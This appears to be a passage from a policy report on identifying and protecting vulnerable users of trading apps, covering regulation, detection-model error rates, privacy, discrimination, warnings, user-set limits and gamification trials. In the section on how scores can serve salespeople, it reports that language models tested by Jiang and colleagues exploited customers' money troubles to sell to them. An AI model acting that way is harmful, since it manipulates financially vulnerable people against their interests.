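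Someone also has to put a value on h. Trading losses and overdraft fees are already in pounds, but stress and a missed rent payment are not. A common approach in economics treats a pound as worth twice as much to a person with half the income, so losing £80 on an income of £15,000 counts the same as losing £160 on £30,000. If a regulator published such values, firms would have less room to choose values that suit them.

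The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* already requires UK firms to monitor how their products turn out for ordinary customers. According to Health & Protection, firms must also identify groups that are not getting good outcomes and find out why. But the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* reports that only a small number of firms used data effectively to find where vulnerable customers were doing worse than others. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most firms in the FCA's work on monitoring could not show that they monitored these outcomes effectively. The review drew on responses from 725 firms across the financial sector, so it does not show how trading apps perform. The FCA suggested that some firms find such monitoring difficult or underestimate how much they need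 to do, while others choose "only to monitor readily available data".

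## Identifying vulnerable users, and the objections to it

A firm that wants to stop prompting vulnerable users, or to measure how its features affect them, first has to identify them. It can ask them, check their credit files or look at how they use the app.

### What a firm can learn about its users

An app could ask customers about their income, debts, work and health, since they know the most about their own circumstances. But people may not want to tell a broker that they are ill, and they have a reason to exaggerate if the app uses their answers to decide whether they can trade options. The answers also go out of date when someone loses a job.

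In practice, firms know little about their customers. For its study of British trading accounts, the FCA asked firms for data on customers' education, employment, attitude to risk and vulnerability. Gathergood and colleagues report that the firms collected little of this data and did not always record it consistently. Even customers' gender was missing in 37% of cases.

Credit files show missed payments and court judgments across many lenders, which customers can't easily exaggerate or hide. But the files are slow to show new trouble, since someone who stops paying today won't be recorded as 90 days behind until 90 days have passed. They also don't cover health or experience. Lenders routinely check them, but trading apps may never.

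Behaviour is the easiest thing for an app to observe. Frequent deposits and night trading were the best predictors of a high score on the FCA's index of potentially problematic engagement, but only 28% of frequent depositors and 26% of night traders had a high score. Many had innocent reasons for these habits. A shift worker may trade at 2am, crypto markets never close, and someone paid weekly may deposit every week.

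A firm also sees only what customers do in its own app. About 10% of users in the British data were active on more than one app, so a customer who looks cautious to one broker may be trading heavily with another.

### How well gambling operators' models work

Gambling companies have tried to detect harmful behaviour for longer than trading apps have. Their models use account records such as bets, losses and deposits to predict which customers have a gambling problem. According to *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a plan for a review of the research, some models can predict later high-risk gambling from a customer's behaviour in the first seven days.

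The same source describes a 2023 study by Auer and Griffiths, who matched online casino players' accounts with the players' own reports of gambling problems. Their two models had areas under the curve (AUC) of 0.73 and 0.67. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen problem gambler higher than a randomly chosen other player. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1, so these models were useful but made many mistakes.

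*Money and mental health*, a review of research that uses financial data, reports that random forest models, which combine many decision trees, predicted problem gambling with over 80% accuracy. This figure may overstate how useful the models are, because if only 0.35% of users are at high risk, a model that never flags anyone is 99.65% accurate.

Researchers also disagree about what to predict. *Integration of artificial intelligence-based solutions into electronic gaming machines for responsible gambling* compares its results with those of other studies, several of which try to identify people who have excluded themselves from gambling. Those people had recognised a problem and acted on it, so a model trained to identify them learns to treat everyone who never asked for help as healthy.

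### When most of the people flagged are not at risk

Even a very good test makes mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Two figures describe a test's quality. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of other people it correctly leaves alone. If p is the share of users who are truly at risk, then:

share of flagged users truly at risk = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

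Suppose an app has 100,000 users and a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In the British data, 0.35% of investors had a high score on the FCA's index and 3.35% had a moderate or high one. The table uses these figures in place of the true share of users at risk, which nobody has measured.

| | 0.35% at risk | 3.35% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users truly at risk | 350 | 3,350 |
| Correctly flagged | 315 | 3,015 |
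| Wrongly flagged | 4,983 | 4,833 |
| Missed | 35 | 335 |
| Share of flagged users truly at risk | 6% | 38% |

The higher figure may be more accurate. In an earlier FCA survey that adapted a standard problem-gambling questionnaire, 3.75% of trading app users met the threshold for a problem. But the survey relied on self-reports, and neither measure identifies people who trade rarely but can't afford to lose money.

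This test is also much better than the gambling models. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be about 0.98. A model with an AUC of 0.73 that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary users would catch about 22% of true cases. At the lower prevalence, 1.5% of the people it flagged would be at risk.

A firm can improve these odds by screening groups in which the problem is more common. Among CFD traders in the British data, 25% had at least a moderate score. If the 90% and 95% figures held for them too, 86% of the people flagged would be true cases. They probably wouldn't hold, because ordinary CFD traders also trade and deposit often. A firm can also wait for repeated signs. *Explainable and Interpretable Forecasts on Non-Smooth Multivariate Time Series for Responsible Gameplay* (2025) describes an online gaming platform whose software flags a player only after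 an unbroken run of risky periods. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives the player more time to lose money.

### Which responses suit an unreliable test

When 6% of flagged users are true cases, the test wrongly flags about 16 people for each one it gets right, so the firm's response has to be something those 16 would hardly mind. In the earlier example, a reminder did £80 of harm to each fragile user. If stopping the reminder prevents all of that harm for the 315 true cases, it saves them £25,200. Stopping it is then worthwhile as long as it costs each of the 4,983 people flagged by mistake less than about £5. If 38% of flagged users were true cases, it could cost each person flagged by mistake up to £50.

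Pausing promotional notifications easily passes this test. So does showing people their total gains and losses, asking whether they can afford to continue, or offering them a deposit limit. Closing an account or forcing someone to sell fails it, because an ordinary customer could lose far more than £5. A firm should take either step only after a person has reviewed the case and spoken to the customer.

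When its software predicted that one player was at risk, the gaming platform chose a middle option and cut the amount the player could deposit by 20%. The player could still play, so a wrong prediction would have done little harm. One player's record isn't enough to tell whether the cut helped.

### The same score can serve a salesperson

A list of people who find it hard to stop trading would be valuable to a firm that wants more trades. Gambling data can already be used both to protect customers and to profit from them, since researchers have also built neural networks to predict how much customers will bet and how much they will win or lose. The danger that firms will exploit vulnerable customers is real, because the language models that Jiang and colleagues tested used customers' money troubles to sell to them.

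Not calculating the score would do little to protect these users, however, because an uplift model can find them without it. A better safeguard is to keep the score from the sales team and use it only to reduce marketing. An auditor could then check whether high scorers get more promotional messages than other customers, but only with access to the message logs of the firm and any outside marketing company it uses.

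### Privacy

Financial records can reveal things that people haven't told their families. Researchers have used them to predict problem gambling, shopping addiction and general well-being. *Money and mental health* describes a study that used spending data to flag unusual periods in people with bipolar disorder. Someone who had asked their bank for such a warning might be grateful for it, but few people would expect one from an app they downloaded to buy shares.

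European and British data protection law gives extra protection to health data, which can include what a firm infers from other data. A firm can reduce the intrusion by using only the trades and deposits it already holds, deleting scores soon after creating them, and asking for consent before it looks at a credit file. These limits would make its assessments less accurate, because a firm can identify a heavy trader from trading records alone but can't tell whether that person is a wealthy hobbyist or is behind on the rent.

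### Exclusion and discrimination

Withholding offers from vulnerable users to protect them can deprive them of something useful, such as the loans that seemed to help applicants in the Nigerian trial. A firm could also use "vulnerability" as an excuse to drop customers who earn it little money.

The law limits how firms can treat groups differently. In the UK, the Equality Act covers characteristics such as age, disability, sex and race, but not income. A neutral rule can still be unlawful if it puts one of these groups at a disadvantage without good justification. In the United States, lenders may not discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance. A lender that stopped offering loans to people on benefits could therefore break the law even if it meant to protect them.

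Errors may also be more common for some groups of users than for others. About 79% of the investors in the British data were men, so a model trained on such data might work less well for women. Researchers have begun to examine this problem in gambling, and *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling* (2025) cites work on indirect discrimination and "fair" detection models.

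Most of these problems are less serious if the firm withholds only the prompt and lets everyone apply on the same terms. The firm should also compare error rates between groups, which requires collecting some of the sensitive data that privacy advocates would prefer it not to have.

### The right to take risks

Adults spend money on many things that are bad for them, and a broker is not obviously entitled to decide that a customer trades too much. Some people enjoy speculation and can afford it. Others may do something worse if they leave a trading app. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the effect of engagement features is less clear-cut for people who would otherwise gamble online, and cite a study of 140,000 British gamblers, about 90% of whom lost money over a year.

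This objection is strong against blocking trades but weak against sending fewer reminders, since a person who wants to take a risk can do so without a message suggesting it. Many people also want help with self-control, like the payday borrowers who were willing to pay for an incentive to stay out of debt. A harder case is someone who has seen and understood their losses and wants to keep risking money they need for rent, though a firm that lends them more or sells them leverage is doing more than respecting their choice.

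### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a firm can break the rule without intending to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

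The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, include the example of software that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in dire financial difficulty. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as an economic situation. The guidelines also allow well-meant uses, such as a bank considering a customer's age or economic situation to support that customer, provided the bank obeys other applicable laws. An app could therefore use a vulnerability score to send someone fewer prompts. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

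The ban leaves several gaps for trading and lending apps:

- Inexperience and poor impulse control are not on the list, although a severe compulsion might qualify as a disability.
- A fixed rule, such as an alert for every 5% price change, is probably too simple to count as an AI system.
- A few small losses may not be significant harm, though the Act recognises that harm can build up over time.

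It is unclear whether the ban covers a model that sends reminders to the most responsive users. Such a model may select many people in debt, but a regulator would have to show that it exploited their economic situation and not just their enthusiasm for trading. No published decision seems to have applied the ban to a trading or lending app.

### Warnings, quizzes and delays

Some protections avoid all of these difficulties because they apply to everyone. The simplest is an extra step before a risky decision. *Enabling DIY investors to make more informed, deliberate decisions* (2026) provides good evidence on which steps work. CIRO, which oversees investment dealers in Canada, ran the study with the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company.

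The trial had 2,991 participants, 84% of them investors, who imagined investing $10,000. They could open accounts for crypto, options and margin trading, which means trading with borrowed money. Everyone saw a standard disclosure about each account. One group saw nothing more, and the others also got one of the following:

- a warning that put the possible loss into dollars
- a checkbox to confirm that they accepted the risks
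- a short quiz about the risks

People who saw only the disclosure opened an average of 1.66 of the three accounts. The dollar warning and the quiz each reduced that number by 16%, and the amount people then put into high-risk investments by 10% to 11%. The checkbox had no significant effect on either, even though it raised people's scores on a test of general knowledge about the risks by a third. The dollar warning did not raise those scores.

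The result for the dollar warning is more reliable than the result for the quiz. About 30% of the people assigned to the quiz dropped out, compared with 21% for the warning and 19.5% for the disclosure alone. If the extra quiz dropouts would all have opened all three accounts, nearly all of the quiz's effect would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but people who struggle with a quiz may well differ from those who finish it.

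Both measures worked best on options, which only 7% of participants had traded. The dollar warning had its smallest effect on crypto, which 39% had traded, and the quiz had its smallest effect on margin accounts. Both measures seemed to affect cautious and moderate investors but not those with an aggressive attitude to risk. The sample included very few aggressive investors, so this difference may be due to chance. If it holds, such warnings will mostly help beginners who are about to buy something they don't understand, and will do little for the heavy traders who had the largest losses in the British data.

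Forced delays did badly in CIRO's focus groups, which included about 25 people. Participants saw a 30-second pause as a countdown, which might encourage them to go ahead rather than reconsider. The delay that reduced defaults in Mexico lasted about ten hours, and borrowers did not know about it in advance. A pause may therefore need to be long enough for someone to do something else, but a pause that long would be hard to justify for a share whose price changes every second. The focus groups also found that people stop noticing warnings when an app repeats them. The most frequent traders will see the warnings most often and may soon stop reading them.

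### Limits that users set

An app can let people set their own limits in advance on how much they deposit, how often they trade or how much they put into one investment. This respects their choices better than a limit set by the firm, and the firm doesn't need to know who is vulnerable. CIRO suggests borrowing the idea from gambling but did not test it in the trial.

A limit works poorly if people can raise it during a losing streak. One solution is to make reductions take effect immediately and increases only after a day or more. Frequent changes to a limit may also be a warning sign. Gathergood and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 European online gamblers in which those who had changed their limits more often were more likely to be excluded from gambling later, either at their own request or by the operator.

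Voluntary limits don't help people who never set one. An app could ask every new customer to choose a limit, with "no limit" as an option, but customers who reach their limit can still move to another app. Switching also affects research on compulsory limits. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) uses the records of 36,194 slot-machine players at one gambling operator, including some from when Sweden temporarily capped deposits. Because the data cover only that operator, a player who hit the cap and moved elsewhere could look like someone who had stopped gambling.

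### Game-like features that encourage diversification

In early 2026, the Ontario Securities Commission published an experiment on whether game-like features could improve people's decisions. It was the regulator's third report on gamification, and again it worked with the Behavioural Insights Team. More than 4,000 Canadians each invested $10,000 of play money in up to eight stocks on a simulated platform called Stockland. Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* explains that a control group used the platform without any of the four features under test:

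- **Diversification score:** a rating out of 100 that changed as people built their portfolios.
- **Goals:** people set a target for diversification and followed their progress.
- **Leaderboard:** people compared their diversification scores with other users'.
- **Badges:** people earned bronze, silver and gold badges for reaching set levels.

All four increased diversification by a small but statistically significant 3.5% to 4.5%. For example, an average portfolio score of 70 out of 100 would rise to about 73. According to TradeInformer's *Canadian regulator’s study shows gamification can improve retail investor behaviour*, the format mattered less than making diversification noticeable. The score worked particularly well for high-risk investors who started with most of their money in a few stocks. If that is right, a feature that everyone sees can help some of the people most at risk without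 anyone having to identify them.

As in the OSC's earlier experiments, using play money may have exaggerated the effect. Diversification also solves only part of the problem, because a person with eight shares instead of two can still trade too often or invest money they need for bills.

The report also covered ways to reduce the harm from game-like features, but the experiment did not test them. BLG's *OSC's Latest Report On Gamification* (2026) notes that the OSC assessed them by reviewing existing research and practice. Investment Executive quotes the OSC as finding "promise" in education, better disclosure and extra steps such as confirming a high-risk trade. CIRO's trial gives reason to doubt that extra steps help, at least when users only have to tick a box.

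The OSC wants regulators to avoid rules that would also prevent helpful uses of these features. *Can gamification help investors*, on the OSC's investor website GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, adds that future research could look at saving habits, appropriate risk-taking and avoiding fraud.

### Fewer prompts for everyone

An app can also protect fragile users by sending everyone fewer prompts. In the earlier example, dropping the reminder would prevent £4,475 of harm across 1,000 users, including all of the harm to the 50 fragile ones, without the firm having to identify them. The evidence that notifications increase trading is stronger than the evidence for any of the warnings or limits above, so sending fewer notifications should reduce trading.

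If apps turn off most messages by default, some people will lose ones they would have found useful. An app could limit this by keeping order confirmations, warnings about leveraged positions and any price alerts that customers set up themselves, and turning off everything else unless a customer asks for it. The Ontario Securities Commission encourages platforms to run A/B tests on how such features affect users, covering good outcomes, such as diversification, and bad ones, such as very frequent trading. A firm that tested a quieter version of its app this way would probably find that trading fell, so few firms are likely to adopt one unless a regulator asks them to.
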